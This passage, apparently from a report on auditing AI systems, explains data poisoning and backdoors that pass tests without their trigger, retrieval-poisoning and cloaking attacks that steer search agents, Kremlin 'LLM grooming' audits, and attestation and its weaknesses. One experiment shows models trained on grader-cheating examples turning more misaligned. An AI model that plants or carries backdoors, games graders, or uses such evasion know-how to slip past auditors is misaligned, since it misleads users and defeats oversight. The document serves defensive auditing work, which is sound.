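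Strict hash checks also discard useful data. For CC3M, they would have rejected 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, including those that a website had just resized. Some hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes them. A publisher can avoid choosing between strict and tolerant hashes by storing the images itself, as the publisher of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does. It can do so because it believes all its images are free of copyright, unlike most of the web.

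### Why reading and testing can miss poisoned data

Even an auditor with exactly the right dataset may miss poisoned documents, because there may be very few of them. Testing the finished model may not help either. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that does not include the trigger, and the auditor usually does not know what the trigger is.

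Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many documents an attacker would need to poison a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger models were trained on more data, as is usual. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

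The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An auditor would therefore be very unlikely to find them by reading a sample. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the others were about as long, the largest dataset held roughly 155 million documents, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. An automated search for gibberish would probably find these documents, but not poisoned text that reads normally. An auditor should also take little comfort from a statement such as "99.9% of our data comes from trusted sources", because the remaining 0.1% could contain far more than 250 documents.

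However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not show that 250 web pages can make a finished chatbot do something harmful. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters or more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

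Separate experiments with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, did create backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But an attacker would have to get those examples into the fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors, so this is weak evidence about what someone could achieve by publishing web pages.

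### Data that is harmful only in combination

An auditor might try to avoid the problem of unknown triggers by testing each dataset separately, for instance by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail because a dataset's effect may depend on what the developer mixes it with.

In the main experiment, researchers told a small language model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples alone, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the original model had written without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered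 in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples teach the model what to associate with German. Every example in the first dataset involves both Michael and a number list, so the dataset doesn't show which of them matters, and the model mostly links the German tendency to the lists. The added clean examples contain lists but no German tendency, which leaves Michael's name as the distinguishing feature. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the effect.

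The same thing happened, though less strongly, with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of an assistant cheating on how its work was graded, paired with an instruction to aim only at passing. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned (broadly, harmful or hostile) answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions that came with this instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction the rate was only 4.5%, so a standard test would have found almost nothing.

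In all of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned small models on data they had constructed, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs with web-scale training data. The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. In the German experiment, general question-and-answer data did not produce the effect. Still, the results show that two datasets that each pass an audit may not be safe together. Auditors need the full list of datasets and a model trained on the actual mixture. They can also look for names, templates or instructions that occur in only one of the sources and test the model with each. In the cheating experiment, an instruction that only resembled the original brought out part of the bad behaviour.

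### Records an auditor can ask for

Some records can help an auditor establish where a dataset came from and what the developer did with it, but most are better for detecting changes to a file than for detecting dishonesty by the developer.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Does it expose a developer who lies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes computed at collection | The files have not changed since then | Little computing, but harmless changes also cause mismatches | Only about altered files, and only if someone else holds the hashes |
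| Signed manifest | Which files and sources the signer declared | Careful record-keeping | No, but it can stop the developer from changing its account later |
| Independent web archive | What a page contained on a certain date | Time to look up and compare pages, many of which are missing | Sometimes, if the developer altered its copy |
| Filtering records | How the raw data became the training set | Storage for the raw data | Only if the developer sealed the raw data beforehand |
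| Proof of training data | The declared data produced this model | Extra computing and usually access to confidential data | Often, but small additions can escape |

A manifest lists the files in a dataset, with their hashes and sources. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one that also covers the data preparation code and the rules for what the developer could include, all fixed before training starts. If the developer later gives the auditor a different file, its hash will not match. But a developer can sign an accurate manifest for one dataset and also train on another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a company that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on data from a public trust. Proof that it used the trust's data would not reveal the private data.

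A dataset's publisher could also deceive users by giving different versions to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for datasets, similar to Certificate Transparency, so that users can check that they all received the same version.

Web archives are useful because neither the developer nor the dataset's publisher usually controls them. An auditor can pick random pages from the training data and compare them with archived copies from around the same date. A mismatch is only a reason to look further, since the page may have changed between the two captures or the website may show different content to different visitors. Even a matching page may be untrustworthy, because archives also preserve poisoned pages. Many pages will have no archived copy, and the originals often disappear. *Public Domain 12M* cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013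 were gone a decade later.

Records of filtering explain why the training set differs from the raw data. An auditor who has the raw data and the filter's code and settings can rerun the filter and compare the results. A match shows that the developer applied the filter, but not that the filter worked. LAION filtered LAION-5B for illegal images before releasing it and described the method publicly, but links to such images remained in the dataset. LAION later found 2,236 suspect links by comparing hashes of the dataset's links and images with lists from child-protection organisations, without having to open any of the links.

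### Errors in the documentation

A developer can also give an auditor false information that it copied in good faith from a dataset's public description. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. They found that popular hosting websites gave no licence for more than 70% of datasets and the error rate for licences was above 50%.

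These errors matter when an auditor has to decide whether a developer was allowed to use its data. Comparing the developer's manifest with the hosting website only confirms that the developer copied the website's information correctly. The auditor has to go back to the dataset's creator, and often to the creator's sources, since a creator may attach a permissive licence to text that belongs to someone else.

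### Proof of training data

An auditor can catch a developer who lies about its data only by connecting the data to the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a method for this a "Proof-of-Training-Data". An honest developer should pass with high probability, and one who declares a different dataset should fail. Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive, so Choi et al. propose cheaper tests.

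1. The developer computes a number from the hashes of all the training data. This number determines the model's random starting point and the order in which it sees the data. Changing the declared dataset afterwards would change both.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, the values of its parameters. The auditor gets these checkpoints together with the data and the code.
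3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that the model had supposedly just seen.
4. The auditor retrains the model over a few suspicious stretches and compares the results with the checkpoints.

The third step works because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

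*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used *d* between two checkpoints, *M* should usually jump at the second one. Checking 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining in the fourth step.

In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tests exposed invented checkpoints and could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Undeclared data is harder to find, because auditors cannot test the model on text they do not have. Retraining part of the run can expose it, but only if the auditor picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small additions to the data, including backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement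 learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance.

Newer methods rely more on repeating randomly chosen parts of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle root before a random draw decides which parts the verifier will repeat, so the developer cannot prepare only those parts. *OVIG* (2026) notes that even an honest repetition can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to allow for small differences.

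*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes a signed record of every training step and repeats about 1% of the steps. (The "witness" is this record, not an outside party that keeps hashes.) For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier studies had found large enough to poison a model. The tests by Choi and colleagues did not detect such additions reliably.

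In these experiments, the undeclared data was spread evenly over the training run. If the data affects *m* steps and the system repeats 1% of steps at random, the chance of repeating at least one affected step is 1 − 0.99ᵐ. This is about 92% if 250 documents are in 250 different steps, but about 5% if they are all in five steps. Putting the documents close together may make the attack less effective, since Souly and colleagues found that a model then needs to see more of them. The auditor can also repeat more steps, but this takes more compute.

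A bigger weakness is that the fast version of the system depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be good enough for a public ranking of research models, one of the uses they propose, but it is much riskier for an audit of a large company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

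Cryptography could remove the need for this trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer using a system called ZkAudit commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers an auditor's questions about both without handing them over. The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite one such method that needs up to a second for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and the models auditors care about most are thousands of times larger.

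These methods can also leave out a model's earlier history. Many companies fine-tune a model that another organisation trained, and a record of the fine-tuning begins with the weights they received. Such a record can show that a company added nothing undeclared, but a backdoor from the original training would already be in the model when the record starts. To rule out such a backdoor, the auditor would need a similar record from the original developer.

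## Web pages and documents retrieved when the system answers

Many AI systems fetch documents when someone asks a question, so an auditor who knows exactly what data a model was trained on may still be unable to explain one of its answers. These documents can change at any time, and the audited party often doesn't control their text or the search engine that finds them.

### From question to answer

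Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the basic process of retrieval. Beforehand, software turns each passage of text in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The stored embeddings form an index. When a question arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. It writes a search query, which may be the user's question or the model's rewording of it.
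2. The retriever, the part of the system that searches the index, turns the query into an embedding too and gives each passage a score for how similar the two embeddings are.
3. It ranks the passages by score and keeps the best *k*, often five or ten.
4. The harness adds these passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

A passage that ranks just below the retrieval cutoff has no effect on the answer, however accurate it is. Chatbots that search the live web usually rely on a search engine's index, and a "deep research" agent may send dozens of queries before it writes a report. Its queries can differ between runs of the same question.

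### What a log has to contain

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in March that applications for a housing grant close on 30 June, and cites the council's website. The tenant applies in June, and the council rejects the application as late. In September, an auditor opens the cited address and finds a deadline of 31 May.

If the log records only the page's address, the error has several possible explanations. The council may have corrected the page since March, or the search index may have held last year's copy. The website may have sent the chatbot different text from what people see. The page may also have been right and the model got it wrong. If the log contains the passage that the model received, the auditor can at least distinguish the last explanation from the others.

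| What the log should hold | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Whether the system searched, and its exact queries | Whether the answer could have come from retrieval at all |
| The passages in ranked order, as delivered to the model | What the model read |
| A hash of each passage, with a copy held by a witness | Whether the operator changed the stored text later |
| The time of retrieval and the age of the copy | Whether the system used an outdated page |
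| The index version | Which other passages the system could have found |
| The model version and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same system |

The hash should cover the text that went into the prompt, because software often strips parts of a page or passes on only the snippet from the search results.

A chatbot's list of citations is a poor substitute for such a log. In tests for GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to infer the model's sources from the text of its answers.

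Even a full record of the retrieved passages may not show how a model used them. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, recorded exactly what ten search agents saw. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, they got only the tool calls and final answers, not the reasoning in between, so they couldn't tell whether the model had at first accepted a false page and later rejected it.

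### How few planted documents can change an answer

Zou and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) added five false texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. If the retriever passes on only five passages, the false texts can fill every place. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

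Later attacks need only one document. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five kinds of planted text, each a single document, on eight models, using 300 questions that the systems had answered correctly before the poisoning. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in 29 to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of text and the set of questions. Newer and larger models resisted better on average. No kind of text worked best on every model, so a system that passes a test with one kind may fail with another.

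These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it.

Bi and colleagues used a stricter measure. They invented brands, planted pages praising them among 72,039 real web pages, and counted how often an agent that had seen a fake brand recommended it, even weakly. They kept the false claim the same but added increasing apparent support to the pages, such as ratings and certificates.

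| Agent | Bare claim | Claim with apparent support | The same, after a warning about poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 36% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% | 65% | 47% |

Across all ten agents, the warning raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for and read independent evidence about a fake brand from about 2% to 17%. But the agents checked weakly and strongly supported claims at about the same rate, and they still recommended the strongly supported brands more often.

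Something similar has happened on the live web. Bi and colleagues cite a March 2026 television investigation that published fake reviews of a made-up fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

An attacker may only need to add a few words to an existing page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents often retrieve the same Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles for many questions on a topic. In a simulation with three open systems, they added as few as 13 words promoting a product to the search snippet of one such page. When an agent received the altered snippet, 38 to 51% of its reports mentioned the product. Like outside auditors, the researchers could not fully test OpenAI's and Google's research agents, because those agents fetch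 pages on the companies' own servers and the test would have meant planting false text on the real web.

### Defences that look better than they are

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five published defences. One, which has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, cut the attack success rate to 12% or less on GPT-5.2 but left rates of up to 86% on a small model, Mistral-7B. This defence is likely to help least with recent events, which are a main reason to use retrieval. *GuardRAG* (2026), which filters passages before they reach the model, reports average success rates of 0.8 to 8% for one attack.

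An auditor who is given an attack success rate should also ask how often the system refused to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that studies usually count a refusal as a failed attack. If a system refuses 90 of 100 questions and gives the attacker's answer to one of the other ten, its reported rate is 1%, although one in ten of the answers it gives is wrong. None of the papers it reviewed reported the share of refusals.

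Defences can also cause errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) asked each question under four conditions, with and without poisoned documents and with and without a defence. Some defences led the model to give the attacker's answer to questions where it had not done so without the defence. A single success rate would hide this, because it combines the attacks a defence stopped with the errors it introduced.

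### Pages that differ for AI crawlers

Websites can often recognise the programs that AI companies use to fetch pages, and can send them different text from what human visitors see. This is called cloaking, and spammers have long used it on search engines. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that AI agents are recognisable enough for a site to show harmful content only to them. In October 2025, the security company SPLX tested cloaking on websites it had built. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity all read the version meant for AI.

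If a site uses cloaking, an auditor who checks a citation by opening it in a browser may find nothing like the chatbot's claim and wrongly conclude that the model fabricated it. The company may then spend months trying to reduce fabrication while the planted page stays in the index. A company can also blame cloaking for a claim that its model did fabricate. Without the stored passage, the auditor can't tell which happened.

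Some people who promote cloaking see it as ordinary marketing. King (2026), in *Quick Tip*, warns against cloaking for Google, whose rules forbid it, but recommends it for ChatGPT, partly to stop competitors from using the chatbot to copy a site's content.

Pages also differ for innocent reasons, such as the visitor's country, device or subscriptions. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the US think tank FDD, notes that quality newspapers in democratic countries usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. An auditor with newspaper subscriptions may find plenty of good reporting on a subject and think the chatbot ignored it, when the chatbot could not read any of it.

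### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers. One of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that its purpose is "LLM grooming", flooding the web with claims so that AI systems will repeat them.

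In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims about a third of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces their full text and method. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in October in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a far lower figure.

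| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten, with no individual results | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Wording | One style neutral, one assuming the claim is true, one meant to produce misinformation | "Yes" or "no", then an explanation and sources |
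| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers with links to the network | 56 of 450 (12%) | 34 of 416 (8%) |

The failure rates differ by a factor of almost seven, but the shares of answers with links to the network are much closer. Three of Alyukov and colleagues' questions were about widely covered stories, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and no answer to those cited the network. Excluding those questions raises the share with links to 34 of 320, or 11%. Pravda pages therefore seem to have reached the chatbots about equally often in both audits. The similarity may be partly chance, since the audits covered different chatbots and Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links.

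Most of the remaining difference probably comes from wording and scoring. One of NewsGuard's prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", assumed a false claim, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. Wording also mattered in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over a tenth for neutral questions.

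An answer such as "some outlets report this, but it is unconfirmed" counts as misinformation under NewsGuard's scoring rules but not necessarily as support under the other study's. Both rules are defensible, since NewsGuard's measures how often a chatbot repeats a false claim and the other measures how often it endorses one.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, which is fair, and they published their own. They also accuse it of confusing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This accusation is too broad because NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, but it does apply to answers with a caveat.

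Their own sample has only 13 questions. Asking a question 32 times shows how much the answers vary but doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. Neither audit can show how often ordinary users come across these claims.

The dates may also matter, because an audit that publishes corrections can improve chatbots' results in later audits if the chatbots find those corrections. Alyukov and colleagues tested the chatbots about six weeks after NewsGuard's report and reused five of its claims. By then, the report was on the web, with those claims marked as false. In an informal retest in November 2025, described by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers.

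### Grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. In their tests, only narrow questions led to Pravda links. They argue that successful grooming would have affected broad questions too.

This is good evidence that coverage matters, but it does not rule out grooming, because someone who deliberately filled gaps with false stories would produce the same pattern. The researchers think this unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, though they concede they cannot exclude it. A commentary in Riddle argues that the two audits are compatible, since propaganda does best where there is little else to find.

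Leaked documents show that some Russian organisations intend to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The agency planned some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. For other campaigns, it built at least three sites resembling Wikipedia, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are not evidence of any effect on chatbots.

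Neither audit had the chatbots' retrieval logs. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search (*Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"*, 2025). When a chatbot repeated a false claim without citing a source, the auditors couldn't tell whether the claim came from its training data or from a page it had just retrieved. The two sources need different remedies, because a company can remove a page from its search results within hours but may have to retrain a model to change what it learned.

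### Later audits

The audits published in 2026 report different figures. The largest, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Their *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) criticises earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them. Software has to score a set of answers as large as Greene and Shapiro's, so an auditor would want to know its error rate.

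GDI, an organisation that monitors disinformation, chose only questions on topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The results of a study by the British think tank Demos fall in between. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the study's 3,000 answers supported claims from an organisation under EU sanctions, and 52% debunked them.

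These results are consistent if the choice of questions explains most of the difference between them. Greene and Shapiro's figure for ordinary questions is the better guide to what most users see. GDI's figure shows what happens when a system finds almost only bad sources, and it is more relevant to someone asking about a small town near the front line.

### Replaying an answer

If the log contains the retrieved passages, an auditor can send the same prompt to the same model again and see whether the disputed answer returns. One rerun is not enough, because answers can vary between runs. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a certain village, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. If a model gives a false answer one time in ten, an auditor who runs the prompt eight times has a 43% chance of missing it, and needs 29 runs to bring that chance below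 5%.

Replay cannot reveal that someone doctored the stored passages before sealing them. It also tests only the model, so the auditor needs a copy of the index to find out why the retriever chose those passages. The model version may no longer be available. Copyright can also stop an auditor from sharing the evidence. Bi and colleagues could release only part of their collection of web pages because many of the sites forbid redistribution.

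The auditor can then remove one passage at a time and rerun the prompt. The effect of passage *i* is

share of runs with the disputed answer − share of runs with it after removing *i*

If the answer appears in nine out of ten runs with a certain page and in one out of ten without it, the page's effect is 0.8, and the page is very probably the cause. But if two pages make the same false claim, removing either one alone may not change the answer, and neither will appear to be a cause. So the auditor also has to remove pages in groups, such as all those with the same wording or owner.

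GDI tried something similar with Claude by excluding 191 websites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the exclusion and for one afterwards. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but other sites may well have supplied the same claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia editors cited Pravda sites, which meant the material could also reach chatbots' answers through Wikipedia.

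### Checking the page itself

An auditor can look for cloaking by requesting the page several times, as an ordinary browser and as an AI crawler, and from different countries. If the versions differ, the auditor still has to find out why. Matching versions don't rule out cloaking, because the site may have detected that the crawler was an imitation, for example because the request did not come from the AI company's network. A request through the company's own crawler avoids this problem, but the auditor then has to trust the company to report what came back. None of these requests can recover what the site sent months ago.

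Independent web archives can sometimes fill that gap. An archived copy from the right week could show that the council's page gave the wrong deadline in March. But a site can also recognise the archive's crawler and might serve it different content, and the copy cannot show that the chatbot retrieved the page.

Repeating the audit every few months can reveal new planted pages and show whether a repair has lasted. The auditor should repeat some questions for comparison and add new ones that nobody has had a chance to prepare for. Audits can still miss brief campaigns that start and end between them.

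A change in the results can also be hard to attribute, since the model, the index and the web may all have changed. An auditor who has the stored passages and access to both model versions can give the old passages to the new model and the new passages to the old one. If the old model does better with the new passages than with the old ones, at least part of the improvement came from the sources. Outsiders who audit a commercial chatbot usually have neither the passages nor the old model, so they can report that its answers improved but not why.

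## Verifying which model and code produced a record

A log may name the model that gave each answer, but the operator's software wrote that name, and an ordinary log contains nothing that proves it. An audit can therefore test one model while customers get another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes why a company might switch models without telling anyone. A smaller model, or a quantised one whose weights are stored with less numerical precision, costs less to run. A company may also send requests to a different version when the usual one is overloaded.

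The most direct check is attestation, in which the hardware reports what code it is running, but this requires a lot of cooperation from the company. A mathematical proof about the model's computation also requires cooperation but no special hardware. An auditor who gets no help can still compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation usually relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. Suppose an insurer says that its claims chatbot runs a certain model with certain published code. An auditor could check this as follows:

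1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it loads, called the measurement. That code then computes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The code creates a pair of keys for signing and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
3. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights, the public key and the random number.
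5. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches the one they computed from the published code.
6. From then on, the code signs every answer with its private key, along with a hash of the question.

The random number stops the insurer from reusing a report made last year, when it was still running the right model. The key lets the auditor check later answers too. Only code with the right measurement has the private key, so a valid signature on an answer means that this code produced it. The auditor still has to read the code, because a matching measurement shows only that the running code is the published version.

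Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried most of these steps on a record of an agent's action. A fresh report passed, and verification failed when Sokolov changed the hash that stood for the model, reused an old report with a new random number, or attached a forged outcome to a genuine report. The security chip was simulated in software and the record was invented, so the test shows that the procedure works but not that any real hardware is secure. Sokolov also notes that many companies leave the model's weights out of the measured state. A report from such a system identifies the software around the model but not the model itself.

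### Running an audit inside an enclave

A company may refuse to give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may refuse to reveal the test questions in case the company prepares for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties put their material into an enclave.

The company and the auditor check the enclave's report, then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the tests and publishes an overall score in a public log, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the model is too large, the enclave can first make a quantised copy and sign a statement that the copy came from the original. After the audit, the company serves its customers from an enclave too. Each customer can get a signed report that links their question and answer to the model's hash and its audit score. A company that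 used a cleaner model for the audit could not produce matching reports if it served customers a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave, no GPU | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, unquantised model |
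|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the ratio is about 48 when calculated from the paper's own prices. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and the enclave about doubles the price.

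Newer GPUs can take part in attestation themselves. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on one such GPU, an Nvidia H100, protection reduced output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. The lost output is therefore a weak objection to using protection for a model that fits on one GPU. Larger models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that the protection did not yet support using more than one.

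### Attested agents

Attesting an agent is harder because agents depend on many outside services. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attested only a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's messages and tool calls for safety problems. The guardrail runs in an enclave, and the developer then loads a private agent into it. Users get a signed report showing that the response passed through the published guardrail, without seeing the agent's instructions.

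The enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one without an enclave. The check caught every simulated attack, including 10 attempts with altered guardrail code and 100 with an altered response.

However, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the attested code sent requests to it over the internet. The attestation report can show which service the code contacted and, with extra checks, that the connection was genuine, but it cannot show which model answered. To establish that, the auditor would need a second attestation, from the model provider.

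In tests on human-labelled content, one of the two guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent to get around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

For logs of an agent's actions, Ghanem and Al-Bander set out a longer series of checks that a record must pass to reach the top grade on their evidence scale. The auditor compares the attestation report with the published measurement, confirms that the signing key belongs to the attested code, and checks the signature on each important record. The auditor then checks the inclusion and consistency proofs against the roots that a witness holds.

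Other proposals extend attestation to more of what an agent does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a platform that runs several agents in one attested virtual machine. The platform logs every tool call, model query and network request with a token linking it to the agent's attested identity. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its authorised job and looks for suspicious patterns across agents.

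### Correct code with false inputs

Attestation identifies code, but the code may work from false information. If somebody has falsified a customer's policy in the database that the insurer's chatbot uses, the enclave will sign an answer based on the false version. Similarly, if a company's server reports a manager's approval that never happened, an attested agent will record it.

Code that matches its expected measurement may still behave unexpectedly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules unloaded, without any warning. Attestation would not have revealed this, because the package was the expected one. An auditor therefore also needs a record of the settings and rules that were active while the system ran.

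Attestation also does not show that all the insurer's activity went through the enclave. The insurer could run a second copy of the chatbot on an ordinary server and send difficult customers there. Those customers would get no valid signatures, but an auditor who looked only at the signed log would not learn about them.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the machine.

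| Attack | Researchers | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Hardware costing less than €50 could extract protected data |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Someone watching encrypted memory traffic could recover secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Mostly the same team as WireTap | The approach also works on newer servers, with equipment costing under $1,000 |

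KU Leuven is the source for the price of the Battering RAM device. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory and that TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5.

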